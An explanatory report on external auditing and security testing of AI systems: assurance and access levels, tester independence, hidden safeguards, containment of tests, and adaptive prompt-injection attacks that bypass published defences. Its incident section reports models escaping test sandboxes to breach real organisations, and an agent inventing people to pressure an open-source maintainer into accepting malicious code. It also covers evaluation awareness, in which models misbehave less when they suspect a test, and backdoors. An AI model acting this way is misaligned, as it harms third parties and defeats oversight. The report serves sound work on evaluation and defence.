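"Audit" is as vague a term as "tested". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to state how far an audit of a leading AI developer went. The levels describe how sure the auditor is of the findings, so an auditor could reach a high level and still conclude that a company's safeguards are very poor.

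**AAL-1, limited assurance.** Auditors spend a few weeks, or at most a few months, on one system. They run their own tests on several versions, with and without some of the safeguards, read a limited set of documents and interview key staff. They take the company's statements largely at face value. They could notice that a basic safeguard fails, but not that staff ignore a procedure which looks fine on paper. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at this level. (Three of the proposal's co-authors work at METR.)

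An **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** audit takes months and covers company practices as well as one or more systems. Auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests to see whether staff conducted them as described, and check that the audited model is the one customers get. They can catch a company that publishes only its best results, but they still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

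At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, several audit organisations follow the company for years. They have full access to its models and may examine any system or decision, including major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the company must pay for the audits. The auditors should catch most concealment, but a reader who thinks the company would exploit any opening still wouldn't rely on them when the stakes are very high.

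**AAL-4, very high assurance.** The audit must work even against a well-funded and determined cheat. It adds tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several teams chosen independently of one another. Brundage and colleagues compare this level of auditing to verifying an arms control treaty.

In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

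Few makers of email agents will spend $300,000 on an audit, but the levels still help the buyer frame a question. Auditors repeat the vendor's own tests only at AAL-2 and above. At AAL-1, a good auditor might attack the email agent, find nothing alarming and never check how the vendor arrived at "0 of 520".

### Who chooses, who pays and who can stop publication

The developer usually decides who tests its system. Brundage and colleagues report that developers take part in testing voluntarily and negotiate each contract separately and in confidence. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms because a company could otherwise look for the most accommodating tester. Sometimes a body other than management can request a review. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but hadn't done so.

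The developer also has a large say in the scope of the review. METR's review of the February report covered only the section on automated research, not the sections on chemical and biological weapons. It would be true to describe the report as "reviewed by METR", but a reader could easily think that METR had reviewed the whole document.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, directly or with credits for using its models, though some decline. OpenAI says no payment depends on the results. That rule prevents the crudest kind of influence, but a client can still pay a firm in full for a harsh report and then choose not to hire it again.

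OpenAI deserves credit for publishing excerpts from its contracts, because most companies keep theirs private. One excerpt lets an outside tester use its work for research and academic publication if OpenAI first approves in writing. It also makes the outputs of unreleased models confidential, along with any work the tester produced by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the public doesn't have that exact version when the tester wants to publish. Suppose a tester breaks an early version in May and OpenAI releases a repaired one in June. The May finding remains confidential unless OpenAI agrees to disclose it.

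OpenAI says that testers need confidential information, and that it reviews their publications to protect that information and correct factual errors. It points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. Both purposes are reasonable, but the excerpt doesn't limit OpenAI to them. It requires approval without listing the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse.

Under more permissive terms in another excerpt, researchers can publish non-commercial work based on the publicly available version without OpenAI's approval. A buyer would need to know which terms applied to a given test. The tester may not be free to say, because one excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential, so the buyer should ask the vendor.

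Anthropic could similarly remove sensitive information from both of METR's 2026 reviews, and METR could say publicly that Anthropic had done so. METR reworded one minor point in the March review, and Anthropic removed nothing from the later one. But Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR says it wants to eliminate such vetoes in future.

Anthropic allowed two reviews that criticised its evidence to be published, which suggests that it didn't use the veto to avoid embarrassment. But the public can see only the reviews that a company lets through, which weakens this evidence. The terms did allow METR to say throughout that it was reviewing each report, so outsiders could have noticed if a review never appeared.

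METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without anyone disclosing that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew after a bad result.

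### The dispute over independence

Critics argue that outside testers depend on AI companies even when the contracts look fair. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. One example is METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lead outside investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

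Critics also object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Such ties might lead a tester to overstate danger, rather than understate it as a tie to the company might.

METR replies that it takes no funding from the leading labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at the labs are well suited to testing their models. This argument has some merit, because a rule against anyone with a former colleague or spouse at an AI company would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

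A tester that refuses the companies' money still isn't independent of them, because it needs them to grant access. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the four-company project and some of its judgements. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. A buyer can reasonably give it credit for disclosing this and still suppose that testers who disclose less are under the same pressure.

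In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

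- Evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company, and their pay should not depend on their findings.
- Each company should admit several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board.
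- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff.

Some signatories run evaluation organisations, which stand to gain from more work on better terms, but readers can easily judge the conditions on their merits. OpenAI's rule on pay already satisfies part of the first condition. Its requirement for written approval conflicts with the third, under which a company could only request redactions, for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security or privacy. Anthropic's general veto over METR's reviews would also have failed the third condition.

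The conditions don't forbid a company from paying its evaluators. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose replacing direct payment with a common fund. Leading companies would each contribute, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

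A fund like this would deal well with the worry about the next contract, since the tester would no longer lose a client over a harsh report. It wouldn't by itself oblige a company to give the assessor access or let it publish, and companies that contribute voluntarily can stop. Brundage and colleagues consider other sources of money, including insurers, regulators and a levy on the industry. Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about how well any of these funding models work, and they don't recommend one.

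### What law and official commitments require

Existing rules require less outside checking than a buyer might expect. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to independent external evaluations, including after release, at least where they can find qualified assessors, as Brundage and colleagues explain. Signing is voluntary, though companies that sign and comply are presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. Meta and Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to use any. The six companies' commitment to the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 is also voluntary. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by licensing independent organisations to judge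 whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks acceptably low, according to an opinion article in Fortune (2026). All of these measures are aimed at the companies that develop the most powerful models. A small vendor that builds an email agent on someone else's model can probably ignore them, so its customers have to ask who checked its results and on what terms.

### Questions about the "external partners"

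The buyer writes to the email vendor again, and this time the vendor answers frankly.

1. *Who were the partners?* A security firm and a university laboratory. If the vendor had refused to name them, the buyer could have given the label no weight, because nobody can check the work of an unnamed partner.
2. *What did each of them do?* The firm sold the vendor the forty attack ideas, and the vendor's staff wrote the thirteen wordings of each. The laboratory read the test plan and sent comments.
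3. *Did anyone outside your company run the test or check the count?* No. Neither partner ever tested the agent.
4. *Who chose them, and did you hire anyone you haven't mentioned?* The head of product chose them. A third firm attacked the agent for two days in January, and the vendor decided not to continue with it.
5. *What did you pay them, and what else do they do for you?* The security firm received a flat fee. It also sells the vendor its mail filter, so it has a larger contract to protect. The laboratory received free use of the product.
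6. *Could you have stopped them from publishing?* Yes. All three contracts require the vendor's written approval.
7. *What did they criticise, and what did you change?* The laboratory advised testing attacks hidden in attachments and in old messages that the agent finds by searching. The vendor had a release date to meet and tested only the bodies of new emails.

The label refers to a test the vendor ran with purchased attacks and a methodology review whose main recommendation the vendor ignored. The buyer should ask the vendor for permission to see the laboratory's comments and to speak to the third firm without the vendor present. That firm, which the sales material doesn't mention, is the only outsider that has attacked the agent.

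## Getting the access that the claim requires

The buyer now hires its own tester to attack the email agent. The vendor offers the tester an ordinary customer account. Whether that is enough depends on the claim being tested.

| Claim | Access the tester needs | Likely mistake with less |
|---|---|---|
| The product resists attacks | The finished product, with the tools, settings and safeguards that customers get | Testing a version that nobody uses |
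| The filter stops most attacks | The same product with the filter on and off | Crediting the filter with attacks the model would have resisted anyway |
| The model itself resists attacks | The model with no safeguards around it | Taking a filter's block for the model's resistance |

Suppose the tester sends 100 hostile emails to the customer account and none succeeds. This is useful evidence about the product as sold, but it doesn't show how much the agent relies on the vendor's mail filter. To find that out, the tester would have to switch off the filter and send the same emails again. If only two succeeded, the agent would hardly need the filter against these attacks, but if sixty did, the buyer would take a serious risk by replacing the vendor's filter with its own.

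More access isn't always better. A tester who switched off every safeguard and reported a 60% success rate would have measured a product that no customer has.

### From customer account to model internals

Until recently, there was no common vocabulary for describing a tester's access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that separates what testers can do with a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which are different from the similarly named AALs that describe how sure an auditor is of the findings. The paper is about tests for dangerous abilities, but the levels work for security tests too.

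| Level | What the tester gets | Errors it removes | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The released product | Testing a different build from the customer's | Confusing a block with a failure; too few runs because of usage limits |
| AL1, "black box" | Prompts and outputs before release, versions without safety training, filters on or off, the model's written reasoning, the system prompt | Mistaking a refusal or a block for inability | Missing weaknesses that the tester's prompts didn't reach |
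| AL2, "grey box" | Also the probabilities behind each output, the filters' responses, and the ability to retrain the model on the tester's own data | Missing rare behaviour through chance; missing behaviour that safety training has suppressed | Missing what the model represents internally but doesn't express |
| AL3, "white box" | Also the model's internal calculations, the filters themselves and full internal test reports | Missing behaviour that no prompt brought out; relying on the vendor's summary of its own tests | Misreading the internals |

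The probabilities at AL2 help because some attacks succeed only rarely. If an attack works once in 500 runs, a tester who sees only outputs and runs it 200 times has a 67% chance of seeing no success. A tester who can see how likely the model was to produce each word may notice after a few runs that the harmful reply was unlikely but possible.

At AL3, testers can also use gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the model would alter the output. Software can follow gradients to find attacks that a person guessing at wordings would miss. Charnock and colleagues report that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026, so the evidence for its value came from models that anyone can download.

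Signatories to the EU's code of practice promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to three standards in the code: they read AL1 as "best practice" and the minimum for signatories, AL2 as "the state of the art", and AL3 as one of the "more innovative" approaches. They accept that others may read the code differently and that meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee compliance.

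The code is more specific about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In practice, testers have had much less. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run the tools they already have and find obvious weaknesses, but they can rarely build new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. Longer tests cause delay, and the developer may change the model so much in four weeks that the results apply to a version it never releases.

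Deeper access can partly make up for a short test, since testers who can see the model's output probabilities get steadier results from fewer runs. Documents help less. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the full training data.

The email vendor can't offer AL2, because it builds on another company's model and probably has no access to the internals. But it can give the tester its system prompt, a test copy of the product with the vendor's own filters switched off, and logs of what each filter blocked. That is enough to check claims about its product and filters. To check a claim about the underlying model, the tester would need the model developer's cooperation.

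### What UK AISI could see at OpenAI

The fullest public example of deep access for a security test is in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which describes how UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The work began in May 2025 and continued through both releases that summer. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI gave them five things that ordinary users don't have.

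The testers had prototypes of the safeguards before release. A tester who finds a weakness in a prototype can check the developer's repair by attacking the prototype again. The two teams did this repeatedly, meeting about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on particular findings. A result from a prototype applies only to that prototype, so somebody still has to test the final version.

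The testers also had "helpful-only" models, from which OpenAI had removed certain guardrails. When a normal model refuses a dangerous request, the tester can't learn whether the monitors that check its output would have caught a dangerous answer. A helpful-only model writes that answer, so the tester can see whether a monitor stops it.

The testers learned which answers OpenAI meant to block from its internal policy on biological misuse. Without the policy, a tester might report a permitted answer as a failure, the same mistake that Chouldechova and colleagues found in an earlier set of jailbreak prompts. The tester might also overlook a forbidden answer because it looked like ordinary biology.

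The monitors were AI models that reasoned in writing, and UK AISI could read the reasoning. A tester with only a customer account can see only that an attack failed. A tester who can also read the monitor's reasoning can find which phrase revealed the attack, or learn that a dangerous request passed because the monitor misunderstood it. The tester can then target that misunderstanding in the next attempt.

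Finally, OpenAI switched off selected safeguards and the system that bans abusive accounts. Suppose a first filter catches 95 of 100 attacks and a monitor behind it catches the other five. The product stops every attack, but the monitor has been tested on only five. With the filter off, the monitor faces all 100, and if it misses 40, the product depends heavily on the filter. Switching off bans matters because developing an attack takes many failed attempts. A ban would end the test early, and the tester might then report that no attack worked when a few more days would have produced one.

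In Charnock and colleagues' terms, this was mostly AL1 access with some elements of AL2. This access made the testers much more efficient than a criminal would be, and OpenAI says some of the failures they found would be much harder to discover without it. The weaknesses were real, but the testers' speed in finding them is weak evidence of how quickly an attacker would.

To judge the danger to the finished product, testers have to turn all the safeguards back on, or at least record what the missing ones would have done. OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that, by the end, developing a universal attack on the full system set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. That is good evidence about an attacker with one account, but weaker evidence about one who spreads the work across many.

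### Safeguards that hide themselves

A tester can allow for a safeguard only if its effects are visible. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the system card disclosed a safeguard with hidden effects, which applied to requests for help with building frontier language models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, copied the card's original wording, which states that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic would make the answers less useful rather than have a different model handle the request. The card's proposed methods, as quoted in Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal state.

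Goldman (2026) explains in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That share is negligible for most customers, but the limits might affect nearly all requests from a researcher testing how well Fable 5 can build AI systems.

Such a researcher would record the weakened answers as the model's best work. Repeating the test would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong result. A hidden safeguard can spoil a security test in the same way. If a filter silently deleted hostile instructions before the email agent read them, the tester would credit the model with resisting attacks that never reached it. The error makes the model look safer than it is, both in tests of dangerous abilities and in tests of resistance to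 attack.

Researchers protested within hours, and Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's fuller explanation, which was that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests. Hiding a safeguard therefore helps a company in a hurry to release a model, but it is bad for testing because testers are among the people who need to probe the safeguard.

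Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. Under the new policy, its apps pass a flagged request to an Opus model and tell the user, while the developer interface blocks the request and returns a reason. The earlier safeguard appears in the changelog, but the original description is gone. Anyone citing a system card should therefore give the date of the version.

Visible safeguards can still confuse a test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in *The Batch*, the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, testers got an outright refusal when Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request through the developer interface. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, they could identify the switch to Opus 4.8 only by searching a separate log. Testers who knew where to look could therefore tell blocks from failures, except where the original hidden safeguard applied. These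 details support a milder complaint than the article's, which was that even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting Fable 5 or a weaker model.

The testers then had to decide how to count the blocked questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's safeguards had blocked. When the testers counted those blocks as failures, Fable scored 55.56% and fell from second place to 94th. Neither score measures Fable's own knowledge of science, because the higher one includes another model's answers and the lower one counts blocked questions as wrong.

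A security tester can avoid the same confusion by recording each attempt as a successful attack, a refusal by the model, a block by a named safeguard, or a reply from a substitute model. The buyer's tester should also ask the email vendor for a written list of every safeguard, including any that act silently. Published rules for a model's behaviour are no substitute for this list. Forethought notes that Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says the model should be open about any help it is holding back, but the hidden safeguard steered the model away from that openness.

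### The risks of wider access

Vendors have good reasons to limit what testers can reach. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe the dangers of giving testers access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, and Google supported the project.

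The report names seven risks. Someone could steal a model, learn enough about its design to build a similar one, tamper with it, or discover how to get around its safeguards. The other three are common to any computer system: accidental leaks, stolen passwords, and accounts that still work after the job ends. In 2023, for example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network. In 2026, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model after a chain of breaches involving third-party tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026).

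Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, and the ability to send prompts and read outputs as one of the least dangerous. Prompt access still carries some risk, because a competitor can train its own model on the outputs. Past test results are also sensitive, since they can show an attacker which weaknesses the developer already knows about. The ratings are expert judgements, and they say that some of the threats are hypothetical, so the ratings are more useful as a checklist than as a measure of how likely a leak is.

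The proposed controls would let a tester use a model without taking it away:

- The developer keeps the model on its own servers or in secure hardware that prevents copying.
- Each tester gets only the access the job needs, through an account that expires automatically.
- Both sides vet staff, log what testers do and review the logs.
- Contracts require testers to report breaches and destroy data afterwards, and protect them when they do research in good faith.

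Charnock and colleagues add that developers can let testers study some internals through a controlled interface, or invite them to work on site. They think these measures already make AL2 feasible for the leading developers. Some tools for deeper access are still awkward to use, and one kind of secure hardware requires everyone involved to be online at the same time.

The strongest argument for taking on the extra risk concerns evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. When they removed passages about possibly being in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another set of runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.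 A tester with black-box access couldn't have run this experiment, because they can't edit a model's reasoning.

Reading a model's written reasoning isn't always enough either. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness inside Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, but the model mentioned it in writing at a rate of only 0.8%. Apollo Research therefore wants outside testers to see the model's internal calculations by default wherever they have reason to suspect evaluation awareness. It also proposes that outside testers get access equivalent to what the developer's own team used, unless the developer can show that the testers don't need it.

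Apollo sells evaluations, so it would benefit from deeper access, just as Google benefits from caution about its models. The experiment is still a good reason to doubt black-box tests of whether a model will deceive its developers. It matters less for the email agent, where the claim is that the product resists hostile messages. The tester can make the emails and mailbox realistic, which takes less work than studying the model's internals. The parity rule also suits the email agent, though. If the vendor's staff can switch off the mail filter for their own tests, the buyer's tester should be able to have it switched off too.

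The two sides are fairly close. Hurel and colleagues want controls so that deeper testing can go ahead, and Apollo expects sensitive tests to take place in isolated environments. But people who agree to an "AL2 test" may still have different kinds of access in mind. Charnock and colleagues include the system prompt and the model's raw reasoning in AL1, while the RUSI report, which uses their labels, puts both in AL2. A contract should therefore list each item the tester will have access to, rather than rely on the label.

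### Keeping the test contained

Anyone who tests a model with its safeguards switched off also has to make sure it can't harm anyone outside the test. In 2026, testers failed to do this in several tests of models' hacking ability.

| Test | What was wrong with the set-up | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models, in environments run by the security company Irregular | The prompts said there was no internet access, but the machines were online | Three organisations whose systems the models entered |
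| OpenAI models, also at Irregular | The same fault, and one fictional target shared its name with a real website | The real website |
| Seven models at UK AISI, 25 to 28 July | Internet access was deliberately on, with no instructions about how to use it | Volunteers and other users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code |

In July, OpenAI became the first to disclose an incident, in which its models escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. That disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. The review found the three intrusions at Irregular, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April, and two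 of the three organisations hadn't noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July about the case involving OpenAI's own models (OpenAI, 2026). A model had mistaken the real website for the fictional target and attacked it, then found and used login details for the site. Irregular was still conducting its audit when OpenAI published its account, but had found no effect beyond that site's own data.

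UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in which the institute deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the volunteer in charge into accepting it. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained the incident within about an hour.

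In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, which may have encouraged it to look outside them. But agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. UK AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that decision as models improved. According to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), critics thought the danger should have been obvious, especially after the Hugging Face incident. The article also credits the institute with releasing some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done.

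Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers who run hacking tests in their own environments to do the following:

- Keep the test off the internet by default, allow a connection only to the model itself, and check this before every evaluation.
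- Have the model look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision and with no internet access.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because agents that can't finish a task tend to look for other routes.
- State the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still holds if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.
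- Watch each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes outside the limits.

Anthropic also built a classifier for its own tests that blocks escape attempts before they run. The company blames the set-up only in part, and says its models also showed motivated reasoning and recklessness. OpenAI's response in early August was less specific. The company promised to review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards for outside tests, and how testers should monitor and stop runs and report incidents. UK AISI said it would add finer network controls and live monitoring, and would require a reason for granting internet access. Such controls could preserve most of the realism the institute wanted, because an agent can download tools without access to the whole internet.

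Anthropic's rules don't cover the buyer's tester, who is attacking an ordinary product, but the tester still has to contain the test. The agent must be able to send email for the tester to find out whether a hostile email can make it send out someone's bank statements. The tester can fill a mailbox with invented statements and route all outgoing mail to a server that stores messages and delivers none. The agent then has the same tools as a customer's agent, but the emails it sends in a successful attack reach nobody. Before the first attack, the tester should have the agent send a few harmless messages to an outside address and check that none arrive.

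## Designing attacks strong enough to test the claim

The buyer's tester has a mailbox of invented bank statements and a mail server that delivers nothing, and now needs attacks. The vendor offers its own 520 attack emails, but it has had since March to adapt its system to them, and a thief who wants the statements will write new emails.

The vendor ran a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker watches how the defence responds and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out. A product that does very well in a static test can do very badly against an adaptive attack.

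### Why fixed attacks mislead

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the time, the model was one of the most resistant on the AgentDojo benchmark, which simulates office, travel, chat and banking tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote attacks specifically for this model, and the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time against the same version.

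In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using the methods they thought most likely to break each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Some of the attacks were automated, such as a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attacks, using up to 800 queries per case. The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

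Attack success rates for most of the 12 defences were originally reported as near zero, and most rose above 90% under the new attacks. The rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. For two defences that mark or repeat text in the prompt to keep the model on the user's task, rates rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. PIGuard, a filter, did better than most, but attacks still succeeded 71% of the time. Earlier the same year, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, 2025).

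Nasr and colleagues also attacked models with no defence, which makes their results much easier to interpret. This table gives attack success rates for some of the combinations they tried on AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
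| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard (Meta's filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google's filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A vendor could have added any of these products to that model, or one that did nothing, and truthfully reported that no attacks succeeded. The search showed that PromptGuard made no difference to GPT-5 Mini, while Spotlighting stopped a fair number of attacks.

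### How far these results apply to commercial products

The attacks wouldn't necessarily succeed 90% of the time against a commercial product. Most of the 12 defences were research methods, and AgentDojo is a simulation, with no security team to close an attacker's account and no user to refuse a payment. When attacking a filter, the search also had access to the filter's confidence in each decision, which an outsider attacking a commercial product would rarely have. But Nasr and colleagues report that combining several filters didn't stop their attacks, so a vendor can't dismiss the results just by saying that its product has several layers of defence.

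An 81% attack success rate against a model from October 2024 is a poor estimate for an agent running on a late-2026 model, because Anthropic's newer models have done much better on prompt injection.

Some defences may be harder to break than those in the table because they limit what the agent can do, whatever it has read, instead of trying to recognise hostile text. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent settles its plan before reading anything untrusted, since most of their attacks would have failed by design. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks each of the agent's actions against a set of permissions. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6%. The researchers used one small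 model and one handwritten attack, and they say a stronger attack might still work.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that Progent withstood attacks when most other defences didn't. A claim by the email vendor that its agent can't send attachments to new addresses without approval therefore deserves more initial confidence than a claim that its filter catches hostile emails. The tester should still try to bypass the approval requirement.

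These experiments are a strong reason to give little weight to a near-zero rate from a static test. The buyer can't infer the rate for its own product from them, so the tester has to attack that product.

### Describe the attacker

A claim that an agent "resists prompt injection" means little without a description of the attacker. The tester should write down what the attacker wants, what they can access, what they know about the defence, what feedback they get, and how much skill, time and money they have.

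Attacks can succeed much more often when they draw on details of the defence. On one model, the search broke the MELON defence 76% of the time without information about how it worked. When Nasr and colleagues supplied full details of MELON, the rate rose to 95%. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design, which is sensible for any product whose documentation is public or whose former staff now work elsewhere.

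Anyone can send an email to a customer who uses the email agent, and anyone can buy an account. An attacker can practise on their own account for weeks, watching what the agent does with each message, and then send the victim a single email. The tester therefore needs two budgets, one for practice and one for live attempts. If a vendor says its customers rarely receive more than a few suspicious emails, that limits only the live attempts. The buyer settles on one skilled person who has two weeks to practise with a customer account and the usual AI tools, but cannot see the filter's internal scores. That person may then send each victim up to 20 emails.

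The description should also cover the user. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when requests left the choice of action to whatever the agent read than when they spelled out the action. "Deal with the overnight email" is an open-ended request of this kind. If every user in the test asks only for a summary of one named message, the agent will probably look safer than it is.

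### Publish the plan and the pass mark first

Fixing the test plan before the first attack makes it harder for anyone to adjust the test to suit the result. One public example is *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), which the testing company SecureIQLab wrote in March to comply with the standard of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. The plan names 18 products that the company was considering, including Model Armor, and schedules testing for May and publication for July.

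It describes 32 scenarios. In 24 of them, the product should stop something harmful, such as an instruction hidden in a document that the AI system retrieves. The other eight are harmless requests that look like attacks, such as security training material about prompt injection. These matter because a product could stop every attack by blocking everything. Nasr and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with no defence but only 39% with PIGuard, so PIGuard's relatively good security result came with a large drop in usefulness.

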